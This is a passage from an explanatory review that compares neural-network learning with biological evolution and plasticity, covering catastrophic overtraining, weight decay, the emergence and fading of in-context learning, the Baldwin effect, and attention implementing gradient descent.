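A related problem affects models pretrained for a very long time. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion weights, saved at different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving as pretraining went on. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 per cent lower on a test of following instructions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent lower on several general benchmarks. The researchers saw no such decline in models with 7 billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

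Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to growing sensitivity. In smaller models they trained, random noise of a fixed size in the weights did more damage the longer pretraining had lasted. They explain this with a simple two-layer network that learns the features of its task one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the loss by s², but noise in the weights then raises it by 2dγ²s, where d is the number of inputs and γ is the size of the noise.

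Suppose d is 10 and γ is 0.1, so that noise adds 0.2s to the loss for a feature of strength s. A feature of strength 1 lowers the loss by 1, and noise adds back only 0.2. A feature of strength 0.1 lowers the loss by only 0.01, and noise adds 0.02. Learning the weaker feature therefore improves the network if its weights stay fixed but makes it worse if they change. A network that learns it resembles a virus that reproduces faster but loses more of its offspring to mutation.

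Greater sensitivity differs from loss of trainability, since a sensitive network may learn new things readily while forgetting old ones. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the small models on six tasks, choosing the best step size each time. Very long pretraining eventually worsened results on the new task in two cases, but worsened predictions of the original kind of text in four.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that overtrained models are more prone both to learn new features and to forget old ones. They attribute this to developers reducing the step size towards the end of pretraining. Gradient descent with step size η can settle only where the curvature is below 2/η, so smaller steps let the network enter sharper regions.

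To test this, Rofin and colleagues measured how much random weight changes altered the predictions of five language models at different stages of pretraining. Two of the models were trained with a constant step size for most of pretraining. Their sensitivity to the weight changes stayed about the same during that time, then rose steeply when the step size began to fall. For one of them, SmolLM3-3B, they also measured forgetting after fine-tuning, which jumped at the same point.

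The timing is good evidence that reducing the step size matters, but the length of pretraining probably matters too. In Springer and colleagues' small models, every run ended with the step size reduced to zero, and the models trained on more tokens were still more sensitive. Rofin and colleagues compared models by their loss on the fine-tuning examples, so their experiments do not show how well overtrained models handle new cases of the task.

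The damage also depends on how further training begins. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares switching abruptly to fine-tuning data with switching gradually and with continuing to use some pretraining text. Both alternatives to the abrupt switch reduced the harm from overtraining while keeping good performance on the new task. A lineage of organisms cannot control how suddenly its environment changes in this way.

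Too much fine-tuning can make a model harder to improve, not just more forgetful. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) examines models that had trained for too long on example answers before reinforcement learning. The slopes of the loss were large, but they did not produce effective changes in the weights or much improvement in performance. The proposed remedies are to blend the weights with those of the original model or to reset particular neurons.

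### Choosing models by what they can learn

In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model with the lowest pretraining loss is also the best one to train further. They pretrained models with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including mathematical and medical reasoning.

| Model and length of pretraining | Weight decay with the lowest pretraining loss | Weight decay with the best results on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning |
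|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion weights, standard | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion weights, standard | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion weights, standard | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion weights, standard | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion weights, seven times longer | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, the best setting for later learning was higher than the best setting for pretraining loss. Some models with a higher pretraining loss therefore performed better after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues measured final performance instead of the speed of learning, so part of the advantage could come from knowledge the models already had, although any such knowledge did not show up as a lower pretraining loss.

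Other settings besides weight decay can have this effect. The sharpness-aware training that Watts and colleagues used slightly lowered performance before fine-tuning but reduced forgetting afterwards. A developer who picks such settings by comparing models after fine-tuning selects networks for what they can learn later. This is closer to lineage selection than to anything in gradient descent, and it can favour trainability even when every training step lowers only the current loss.

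## In-context learning compared with biological plasticity

Unlike trainability, in-context learning can help a network during its current training, so it can develop without developers selecting for it.

### A response to cues, with the weights fixed

The water flea *Daphnia* grows a protective helmet and a tail spine when it detects chemicals released by predators. A genetically identical flea that detects none grows neither. In *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) compare the flea to a transformer, the type of network behind most large language models. A transformer's output depends on its weights and on its prompt, the text or examples it receives, much as the flea's form depends on its genes and on the water around it. Attention layers let the transformer use information from earlier in its input, but it does not retain what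 it learned from one prompt when it receives the next.

Training rewards in-context learning directly. A language model learns to predict the next token, and its loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the correct token. Suppose a story has a character whose name could be any of 1,000 equally likely names. A network that ignores the earlier text has a loss of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, every time the name appears. A network that gives the name a probability of 90 per cent after its first appearance has the same loss the first time, but about 0.1 each time after that. If the name appears five times, the first network's total loss on it is 34.5 and the second's is 7.3.

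In-context learning lowers the loss within a single training example, so it needs no second-order selection. It does need text in which earlier tokens help to predict later ones, because using unrelated tokens would not lower the loss.

### Whether it is evolvability one level down

In-context learning could instead be a form of evolvability inside the network. On this view, the network's internal activity corresponds to the genotype, each example in the prompt changes that activity, and training has made these changes likely to be useful. Some biological plasticity works by variation and selection. During an infection, for example, immune cells mutate their antibody genes, and the cells with the best-binding antibodies multiply. Whether a network does anything similar depends on the algorithm it runs on its prompt.

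Even if it did, the network as a whole would still show plasticity, because a prompt does not alter the weights, just as an animal does not pass its mutated antibody genes to its offspring. A network can also learn in context without being able to change in any lasting way. The copying network in the first section handled a new task as soon as it saw examples, yet gradient descent could not change it.

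"Evolvability" could be defined to include changes in internal activity, but then the puzzle of its delayed benefits would disappear. *Plasticity and evolvability under environmental variability* (2022) likewise treats plasticity and evolvability as alternative ways of coping with change. In its account, plasticity should evolve when conditions are predictable enough within a lifetime for an individual to adjust, but too unpredictable across generations for a fixed trait to suffice.

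### What plasticity costs

*The role of phenotypic plasticity in the establishment of range margins* derives mathematically that perfect plasticity should eventually evolve if plasticity has no costs. *Environmental change and the rate of phenotypic plasticity* distinguishes two kinds of cost. Maintenance costs arise in every environment, because an organism has to keep the machinery that detects and responds to cues. Production costs arise only when the organism responds. Maintenance costs are the usual reason to expect selection against plasticity in stable environments.

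The costs of plasticity have been hard to find. *Spatial and temporal heterogeneity alter the cost of plasticity in Pristionchus pacificus* cites a meta-analysis of 27 studies that found them tiny, if they existed at all. Even the defensive spine of *Daphnia*, often used to illustrate these costs, had a negligible one. In *Evolution of thermal tolerance and phenotypic plasticity*, populations became 1.5 to 2.9 times as plastic as their ancestor under fast temperature fluctuations, without growing much worse in stable conditions.

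Learning may be an exception. Fruit flies bred for better learning had shorter lives and competed less well as larvae, according to *The quick are the dead*. But in *What are the costs of learning?*, wasps bred to learn quickly lived as long as other wasps and carried as many eggs. The only sign of a drawback was that their learning ability declined once selection stopped.

*Characterization, costs, cues and future perspectives of phenotypic plasticity* distinguishes the limits of plasticity from its costs. Plasticity is limited when a plastic genotype cannot match the trait that a specialised, fixed genotype produces. An organism may also be unable to read its cues reliably. *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation* cites an experiment in which the alga *Dunaliella salina* evolved less plasticity under unpredictable conditions.

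### Sine waves and handwritten characters

Ku and colleagues tested whether stability and reliable cues affect transformers the way biologists expect them to affect organisms. They used in-weights learning, in which training stores task knowledge in the weights, as the counterpart of genetic adaptation. They trained small four-layer transformers on two tasks.

| | Sine waves | Handwritten characters |
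|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Ten points on a wave, then a new position | Two labelled images, then a new image of one of the same characters |
| Correct answer | The height of the wave at the new position | The character's current label, 0 or 1 |
| Cue reliability | Less random noise in the ten points | A higher probability that the labels in the prompt are correct |
| Environmental stability | The wave changes less between training steps | Labels change less often between training steps |

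The waves had the form A sin(x + φ). At each training step, the new values of A and φ were α times the old values plus (1 − α) times freshly drawn ones. Each wave was therefore unrelated to the last when α was 0, and the wave never changed when α was 1. The second task used 1,623 characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwriting from many alphabets. Each character kept its label from one step to the next with probability γ, and α was 2γ − 1, so a label was as likely to change as to stay when α was 0.

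To find out which kind of learning a network relied on, Ku and colleagues gave it prompts that conflicted with its current training task. They then calculated a preference score:

S = E_W/(E_C + E_W)

E_C is the network's error measured against the answer the prompt implies, and E_W is its error measured against the answer the training task implies. Suppose the prompt implies 0.8, the training task implies −0.2, and the network answers 0.6. The squared errors are 0.04 and 0.64, so S is 0.94, which indicates strong reliance on the prompt. A score near 0 indicates reliance on the weights. A score of 0.5 is ambiguous, because a network that used neither source and always answered midway between the two implied answers would also get it.

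After 50,000 training steps, networks trained in stable environments relied more on their weights, and this reliance rose steeply as α approached 1. One of the paper's headings states the opposite, but the text and figures support this result. Networks relied more on the prompt when the environment was volatile and the cues were reliable. For the characters, cue reliability mattered most at any α below 0.95.

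These results match the biological theory, but part of the effect in the sine-wave task may come from reduced variety rather than stability. Averaging each new wave with the last one makes the task more stable, but it also makes the waves more alike. At an α of 0.8, the long-run spread of A and φ is only a third of the spread at 0, so a network can do fairly well by storing one typical wave. The character task does not have this problem, since both labels remain equally common at every α below 1.

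The results departed most clearly from biological theory when the labels in the prompt were always correct. Networks then kept relying on the prompt even if the characters' labels never changed. Ku and colleagues suggest that maintaining in-context learning may put almost no burden on a transformer, or that learning to memorise the labels may be too hard.

One simple reason perfect cues matter so much is that they leave little for memorising to improve. If 95 per cent of the labels in the prompt are correct, a network that relies on them has an average loss of at least about 0.2, which memorising stable labels could reduce to zero. If all the labels are correct, copying them can already bring the loss close to zero. *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XV* describes the biological equivalent, in which a population with perfect plasticity can follow a changing optimum without its non-plastic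 genes evolving. Because the measured costs of plasticity are small, real organisms may resemble these networks more closely than the organisms in the theory do.

### Why the cheaper strategy comes first

Networks also changed strategy during training. With characters whose labels never changed, they relied on the prompt at first and gradually shifted to their weights. With sine waves at an α of 0.8, they shifted from their weights to the prompt.

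Ku and colleagues explain the order by how hard each strategy is to learn. Memorising labels for 1,623 characters takes many examples, whereas copying a label requires only finding the matching image. For the waves, one typical curve is easy to store, but working out a new curve from ten points is more complicated.

They measured each strategy's total loss over the whole of training, in an environment where only that strategy worked. A strategy that a network learns quickly has a low total, because the loss is high for only a short time. The total was lower for in-context learning on the characters and for in-weights learning on the waves, so in both tasks the strategy with the lower total came first. This is close to the claim that a strategy learned faster alone is also learned faster in competition, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

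A further experiment reduced the number of characters from 1,623 to 100. Seeing every one of N characters takes roughly N ln N examples, so the number needed fell from about 12,000 to about 460. With 100 characters, an α of 0.999 and 95 per cent of labels correct, the network relied on its weights at first, with a score below 0.2, and switched to the prompt later, reversing the earlier order.

The late switch may occur because labels still change even in such a stable environment. At an α of 0.999, each label changes about 25 times in 50,000 steps. The step size also shrinks towards the end of training, which would make it harder for the weights to keep up with these changes. The experiment is good evidence that the difficulty of memorising affects which strategy comes first, although reducing the number of characters may also have made in-context learning less likely to develop.

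### The training data that favour in-context learning

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) provide evidence for that second effect in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They also used Omniglot characters, but each prompt had eight labelled images, and in most experiments the labels never changed. To test for in-context learning, they gave the networks characters that were absent from training and randomly labelled them 0 or 1.

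In-context learning became stronger when more of the prompts were bursty, meaning that the character the model had to label appeared several times in the same prompt. It also became stronger as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800, which made each one rarer. Giving each character several possible labels helped too, provided the label stayed the same within a prompt. Using varied drawings of each character instead of a single image also helped, and this hampered memorising more than in-context learning.

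Burstiness works like a reliable cue, because the answer is usually in the prompt. Changing labels resemble a volatile environment. Rarity is a little different, because a rare character's label may be stable but the network seldom has a chance to learn it.

In most of these experiments, more in-context learning meant less in-weights learning. The two coexisted when some characters were much more common than others. Chan and colleagues made a character's frequency proportional to 1/rᵏ, where r is its rank from most to least common. With 12,800 characters and a k of 1, the ten most common make up about 29 per cent of the data, compared with 0.08 per cent if all were equally common. The networks memorised these common characters and used the prompt for new ones. Word frequencies in natural languages follow the same pattern, with a k of about 1, which may help explain why language models learn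 in both ways.

Recurrent networks, an older type that reads its input one item at a time and carries a summary forward, never did better than chance on the same test, so the right data alone were not enough. Similarly, an organism cannot respond to a cue it cannot detect.

### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained on similar data for up to 50 million steps in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. In-context learning rose, peaked and then slowly disappeared, even though every training prompt contained the answer. The training loss kept falling, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed the change.

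Making the networks deeper did not prevent the decline, but more characters and moderately unequal frequencies slowed it. Weight decay worked best and seemed to stop the decline over the period tested, as long as it was not too strong. Wider networks also kept the ability for longer, which suggests that the two strategies compete for the network's capacity. None of these experiments used a large language model.

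Singh and colleagues suggest that in-context learning fades, even when it already solves the task, because attention never matches two images perfectly. If copying gives the correct answer a probability of 99 per cent and memory gives it 99.99 per cent, both are nearly always right, but their losses are about 0.01 and 0.0001. In biological terms, this imprecision would be a limit of plasticity rather than a cost.

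In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in a two-layer transformer by making the matching image in the prompt identical to the query image. In-context learning then persisted. The same change worked in a 12-layer network, although in-context learning normally fades so slowly there that the comparison is less complete.

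In the two-layer network, the strategy that replaces in-context learning still relies on the prompt, using memory to choose among the labels that appear there. Suppose that in training one character always has the label 24 and another always has 25, and a test prompt swaps them. Asked about the first character, the network answers 25 early in training, as the prompt implies, and 24 later on. But if 24 does not appear in the prompt, the network rarely answers 24, even late in training.

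Given these results, the networks that kept relying on perfectly reliable prompts might have stopped doing so with longer training. Ku and colleagues trained each network on 6.4 million prompts, whereas the two-layer network took about 20 million to change strategy. The two studies used different step sizes and tasks, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

### When memorising overtakes a general rule

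*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for when such changes happen. In one of the paper's tasks, a network predicts the next ball drawn from an urn, given the earlier draws. The network can treat the urn as new and estimate its contents from the draws alone, or it can work out which urn from training this one most resembles.

Suppose training used two urns, one with 80 per cent red balls and one with 20 per cent, and three of the first four balls drawn are red. The memorising strategy assigns a high probability to the first urn and a 76 per cent probability to red on the next draw. The general strategy, which starts by treating every mixture as equally likely, gives red 67 per cent. Both strategies use the prompt, so both are ways of learning in context.

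In a simplified form, the formula for the balance between the strategies is:

log odds of memorising = cN^(1−a) × ΔL − ΔK

N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the loss is with memorising, and ΔK is how much more complex memorising is. The constants c and a come from fitting the formula to trained networks. Early in training, the complexity term outweighs the loss term, so the network uses the general strategy. As N grows, the loss term becomes larger and the network shifts towards memorising.

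Suppose c is 1, a is 0.5, ΔL is 0.1 and ΔK is 10. The two strategies are then equally weighted after 10,000 steps. If ΔK doubles because there are more urns to memorise, that point moves to 40,000 steps. In Wurgaft and colleagues' transformers, the time to the switch also grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks. With enough tasks, the switch might never happen in practice.

The formula predicted the networks' outputs closely in three kinds of task, with only three fitted constants in each. Its weak point is how it measures complexity. The researchers estimated this from how far a computer could compress the code and data for each strategy, which may not reflect how hard the strategy is for a transformer to implement. The formula does predict when the general strategy gives way, so Ku and colleagues' objection that this approach concentrates on the best final strategy and has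 trouble explaining changes during training seems too strong. However, the sine waves show that the strategy that relies on the prompt does not always come first.

### Genetic assimilation

Ku and colleagues compare the fading of in-context learning to genetic assimilation, in which a trait that first appears in response to an environmental trigger comes to develop without that trigger. In the best-known example, the biologist Conrad Waddington exposed fruit fly pupae to heat, and some grew wings without the usual cross-veins. By breeding only from those flies, he eventually produced a line that lacked the cross-veins even without the heat.

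The usual explanation is that the trait appears once many small influences add up to a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10, heat adds 4, and the flies' genes contribute between 4 and 8. Without heat no fly shows the trait, and with heat those whose genes contribute more than 6 do. Breeding from the flies that show it raises the genetic contribution each generation, until some flies pass 10 without any heat. Flies don't pass on the effect of the heat; it only reveals which of them already have the genes that contribute most.

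A transformer that shifts from relying on the prompt to relying on its weights goes through a similar sequence, but the cause may be different. In Waddington's experiment, the flies' response to heat determined which of them bred, so plasticity guided the genetic change. In the character tasks, training on the correct labels can store them in the weights whether or not the network has first learned to use the prompt. The two-layer transformer's late strategy also still depends on finding the right label in the prompt, so its assimilation is incomplete.

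### The Baldwin effect

In 1896, the psychologist James Mark Baldwin and others proposed that learning could also speed up the evolution of an innate trait. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated an extreme case. Each organism had a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations was useful. The gene for each connection could be correct, incorrect, or "?", which left the connection to learning. Organisms learned by trying random settings for those connections, up to 1,000 times.

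The simulation began with 1,000 organisms. On average, half of their genes were "?", a quarter were correct and a quarter were incorrect. A single incorrect gene made success impossible, so only about three of the 1,000 would have had any chance. An organism with ten correct genes and ten "?" genes had a 1 in 1,024 chance of success on each guess, and a 62 per cent chance over 1,000 guesses.

Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, give the fitness of an organism that succeeds on guess g as:

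w = 1 + 19 × (1 − g/1,000)

An organism born with every connection correct has a fitness of 20, one that succeeds on its 500th guess has a fitness of 10.5, and one that never succeeds has a fitness of 1. Without learning, every genotype except the perfect one has the same fitness, so selection cannot favor genotypes that are nearly correct. With learning, organisms that have more correct genes tend to succeed sooner and leave more offspring.

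In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, incorrect genes disappeared but many "?" genes remained. Selection put little pressure on organisms to replace the last few, because an organism with only one "?" needs two guesses on average and has a fitness of about 19.96. Fontanari and Santos therefore argue that the original work showed only that selection favours learning. To test for the Baldwin effect itself, they ran the simulation many times, continuing each run until all the organisms were identical or a correct outcome had become impossible. Without learning, the fully innate solution would take over in an estimated one in ten million runs. With learning, it took over in 16.7 per cent of runs, after about 2,000 generations on average.

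Learning made the innate solution less likely to take over if correct genes were common at the start and "?" genes were rare. Allowing too many guesses also made this less likely, because learners then did almost as well as organisms born with the solution. Hinton and Nowlan noted that learning's benefit to evolution matters only where evolution would otherwise struggle to find a path. They also distinguished their argument from the more common one that learning helps with unpredictable conditions, since an innate solution is useful only if conditions stay the same.

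Nobody appears to have shown a Baldwin effect in transformers. Ku and colleagues leave open whether early in-context learning helps a network to store solutions to difficult tasks in its weights. The closest evidence is for the reverse effect, in which a memory-based strategy that develops more slowly helps in-context learning to appear. When Singh and colleagues trained their two-layer network in 2025 on data that only in-context learning could solve, it learned very slowly. It learned quickly once they gave it a second layer, which both strategies use, from a network that had already developed the memory-based strategy.

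A direct test would use a task that networks rarely manage to store in their weights. It would train some networks with helpful examples in the prompt and others without them, then compare how soon each group could answer with no examples. The helpful prompts might even delay in-weights learning. When a network can already get the right answer from its prompt, the loss is low, so gradient descent changes the weights very little. Similarly, organisms that learn a solution too easily gain little from being born with it.

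## Which learning algorithm a network runs on its prompt

In-context learning changes no weights, so the network must learn by computing on the prompt. In small transformers, researchers have found computations closer to gradient descent, statistical estimation or copying than to an evolutionary process of trying out variants and keeping the best. Which of the three they find depends on the task and the training data.

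### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. From each token, an attention layer computes three more lists, called its query, key and value. To update a token, the layer computes a score between that token's query and the key of every token it can use. It then multiplies each value by its score and adds the total to the token. Before the multiplication, standard attention uses a function called softmax to turn the scores into positive shares that sum to 1. Linear attention uses the raw scores. Most layers contain several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different weights.

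One linear attention layer can do the same calculation as one step of gradient descent, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Suppose a prompt contains two examples of an unknown rule, in which the input 1 gives 2 and the input 2 gives 4, followed by the query 3. To learn the rule by gradient descent, one could fit a model that outputs wx, starting with w = 0. If the loss is the sum of the squared errors divided by 2N, where N is the number of examples, a step of size η changes w by:

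Δw = (η/N) × Σ(yᵢ − wxᵢ)xᵢ

With η = 0.2, the step raises w to 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so the model outputs 3 for the input 3.

The attention layer produces the same prediction without calculating w. Apart from a minus sign that cancels out at the end, each example's key is its input and its value is its output. The layer multiplies each key by the query to get a score, multiplies each value by its score, adds the results, and multiplies the total by η/N. For the query 3, the scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, so the answer is 0.1 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 3. The two calculations always agree because they multiply the same numbers in a different order. Gradient descent first multiplies each example's input by its output, while attention first multiplies the input by the query.

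The layer also updates the examples by subtracting the model's new answers for them, 1 and 2, from their outputs, which leaves errors of 1 and 2. A second layer treats these errors as the outputs and adds 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5, for a total of 4.5. A second step of gradient descent raises w to 1.5, which also gives 4.5. More layers would bring the answer closer to 6, the correct answer if the rule is to double the input.

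*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that training may not find suitable weights even if they exist. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems, each with ten examples and a new rule. Its loss matched that of one gradient step with the best step size. They then corrected for scale differences that do not affect the output and averaged the layer's weights with those of the construction, which left the loss unchanged. The layer and gradient descent also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those used in training, which suggests that they use the same method.

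Networks with several layers did better than ordinary gradient descent run for the same number of steps. They matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each layer to make the curvature of the loss more even. A single softmax attention head could not match gradient descent. Two heads came closer, because one could cancel most of the error that softmax introduced in the other.

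### Networks trained to predict sequences

Those networks were trained only on regression problems, and each token already held an input together with its output. Language models don't receive data paired this way. To get closer to language modeling, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers to predict the next element of a sequence. Each element was a list of numbers, and in the simplest task the next element was the current one multiplied by a matrix, plus noise. Every sequence had its own random matrix, so a network had to estimate the matrix from the sequence so far and could not rely on one stored in its weights.

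To do this by regression, a network must first pair each element with the one that follows it. The researchers looked for this pairing with linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to predict some quantity from a network's internal activity. After training, a probe could recover the previous element almost perfectly from the first layer's output. Probes on later layers predicted the next element more and more accurately, as expected if each layer improves on the previous layer's prediction.

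Comparing weights gave the clearest results for networks with only linear attention. In a single layer, the trained weights almost exactly matched those that carry out one step of gradient descent. In a six-layer network, 16 numbers per head could replace the original 3,200 with almost no loss of accuracy. But the researchers could not exactly match this compressed version to the algorithm they had proposed for deep networks, so they also relied on probes for those networks.

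The evidence for standard transformers is less direct. As a sequence went on, the errors of three-layer and seven-layer networks fell almost exactly as they did for three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm, respectively. The match is more convincing because the researchers had tuned the algorithm for accuracy, not for resemblance to the networks. But different algorithms can have similar errors, and a probe can find information that the network does not use.

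Pairing neighbours also explains a characteristic mistake. When the researchers gave a trained network regression examples in the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, it paired y₁ with x₂ as if the first output determined the second input, so its error rose briefly before it fell. Language models sometimes show the same early rise, although they handle far more complicated sequences. The study calls its network a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained model that itself runs an optimisation process with its own objective.

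### Algorithms that give different answers

Gradient descent is only one way to get a good answer from a prompt. For the earlier examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the query 3, other methods give different answers:

| Algorithm | What it does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| One step of gradient descent, η = 0.2 | Moves the slope part of the way from zero | 3 |
| Copying | Finds the most similar input, 2, and repeats its output | 4 |
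| Ridge regression | Fits a slope but keeps it closer to zero, to allow for noise | 5 |
| Least squares | Finds the slope with the smallest squared error | 6 |
| Bayesian estimate over seen tasks | Averages the slopes seen in training, weighted by how well they fit | 6.9 |

The ridge answer assumes that the noise and the possible slopes both have a variance of 1. The last row assumes the same noise and a network trained on only two slopes, 1 and 2.5. These slopes have squared errors of 5 and 1.25 on the examples, so their weights are proportional to e^(−5/2) and e^(−1.25/2). The slope of 2.5 gets 87 per cent of the weight, so the weighted average slope is 2.3.

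A single prompt cannot identify the algorithm, because one gradient step with η = 0.4 would also give 6. Researchers therefore vary the number of examples, the noise, the number of inputs and the training tasks. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes work by Akyürek and colleagues in which transformers trained on linear regression gave answers close to those of both gradient descent and ridge regression.

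The copying account comes from studies of induction heads. With the help of an earlier layer, an induction head finds a previous occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a text has already mentioned Ada Lovelace, the next "Ada" makes "Lovelace" more likely. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) shows that, with softer matching, the same circuit behaves like older language models that combined word counts from longer and shorter stretches of text.

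Copying becomes less accurate when there are many inputs, because even the closest earlier example is usually not very close. Least squares stays accurate if the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of inputs. In the sequence experiments, when there were enough inputs, von Oswald and colleagues could replace any one attention layer after the first with a linear layer and lose little accuracy. An induction head needs softmax to single out the best match, so this result is evidence against copying in those networks. It is not evidence against the first half of the induction circuit, which pairs neighbouring tokens in both accounts.

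### Whether the results extend to language models

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) argues that the regression results may not hold for language models. Researchers trained the small transformers on the same kind of problem they tested them on, whereas language models acquire in-context learning from ordinary text. The construction also needs key and query matrices in which over 99.99 per cent of the entries are zero, and the language model LLaMA-7B has much less sparse matrices. Shen and colleagues also gave LLaMA-7B eight news examples in ten different orders. Its predictions changed with the order, whereas the result of a gradient step on all the examples at once would not.

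The difference in training is the most serious of these objections. A network with few zeros in its matrices could do the same calculation by spreading each input over many of its internal numbers. Sensitivity to order rules out only gradient descent that uses all the examples at once. In a language model, each token can draw only on earlier ones. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), the construction then becomes a form of gradient descent that takes the examples one at a time and may never reach the best solution.

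Newer studies examine language models directly. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with heads that produce function vectors in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. A function vector is a list of numbers that represents the task in a prompt, such as giving the opposite of a word. Adding it to a model's internal activity can make the model do the task without examples.

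The researchers disabled heads by replacing their output with its average, and measured accuracy on prompts with ten examples. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, provided the main function-vector heads stayed intact. Disabling function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. Earlier studies had mostly measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and induction heads matter more for that. Many function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training, but no function-vector heads had turned into induction heads, so copying may help the more abstract mechanism develop.

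Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen-3 models with 8 to 32 billion weights up to 49 noisy points from a random function and asked for its value at a new position. With enough points, the models' errors came close to those of Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that had the advantage of being given the smoothness of the functions. The models' errors were also well below those expected from copying the nearest point, so the models must be doing more than that. They could be averaging over several similar points, but the errors alone are not enough to identify the method.

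There is good evidence that strict copying does not fully explain how language models learn from their prompts, but little evidence that favours gradient descent over other forms of regression. The models may also use different mechanisms for different tasks.

### How many tasks a network has to see

In the Bayesian account, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021, a network learns during training which tasks exist and how common they are. The examples in a prompt then increase the weight of the tasks that fit them. This account is the closest to natural selection, because Bayesian learning has the same form as the replicator equation. But Bayesian learning includes no mutation, so a network that knows only the tasks from training can combine them but cannot add a new one.

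*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested whether transformers have this limitation. The task was linear regression with eight inputs and up to 16 noisy examples. Each network trained on a fixed set of up to about a million rules. The researchers compared the networks' answers with the Bayesian estimate over the rules in the set, which gives the lowest possible training loss, and with ridge regression, which is the best method for new rules from the same distribution.

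Networks trained on up to 64 rules closely matched the Bayesian estimate. They did as well as possible on those rules and badly on new ones. With more rules, their answers moved towards ridge regression. The effect of further training on the same rules changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Just below the threshold, it made the networks rely more on the rules they had seen, while above it, it brought them closer to ridge regression, even though the Bayesian estimate would have given a lower training loss. With 32,768 rules, the networks also did as well as ridge regression on rules halfway between two that they had seen.

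Weight decay lowered the threshold. Making a small network larger raised it, presumably because a larger network can store more rules. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, whereas the space of possible rules grows exponentially, so the networks did not succeed simply because their training rules lay close to every possible rule.

The range of the training tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats each rule as a point on a sphere and trains networks only on rules within a certain angle of one pole. The networks could solve rules near the opposite pole only if that angle reached about 120 degrees, which on an ordinary sphere covers three quarters of the surface. Raventós and colleagues did not exclude a region of rules from training in this way.

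Wurgaft and colleagues disagree that the general solution is non-Bayesian. Ridge regression is the Bayesian answer if every possible rule counts as a candidate, and a preference for simple strategies can explain why a network adopts it. Their more important disagreement is about longer training. In their experiments, networks trained on many tasks still moved slowly towards memorising, so the threshold might only mark the point at which memorising takes longer than the training run.

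Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to predict sequences of ten possible states, in which a table of probabilities linked each state to the next. They found evidence of two thresholds in training diversity, measured by K, the number of tables in training. Below the first threshold, the networks memorised the tables. Above it, a circuit that worked for new tables formed first. Memorising later replaced that circuit, after a delay that grew roughly in proportion to 1/(K₂ − K)², where K₂ is the second threshold. Gibson and colleagues propose that beyond K₂ a network cannot store the tables reliably and so never switches. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) derives a similar contrast mathematically, with an error on new tasks that rises during training when tasks are few and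 falls steadily when they are many.

The two solutions used different circuits. For new tables, the network used an induction head, which estimated the probabilities from what had followed the current state earlier in the sequence. For memorised tables, it pooled information from the whole sequence to identify the table and then retrieved its stored probabilities. The induction-head and Bayesian accounts can therefore both be correct for networks with the same architecture, depending on the training data.

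### Familiar and unfamiliar environments

A network trained on few tasks resembles populations that re-adapt quickly only to environments their ancestors faced, such as the Avida programs that evolved with a fixed mutation rate and the gene networks with developmental memory. In each case, training or evolution had produced a limited set of solutions, and new conditions only determined which one appeared.

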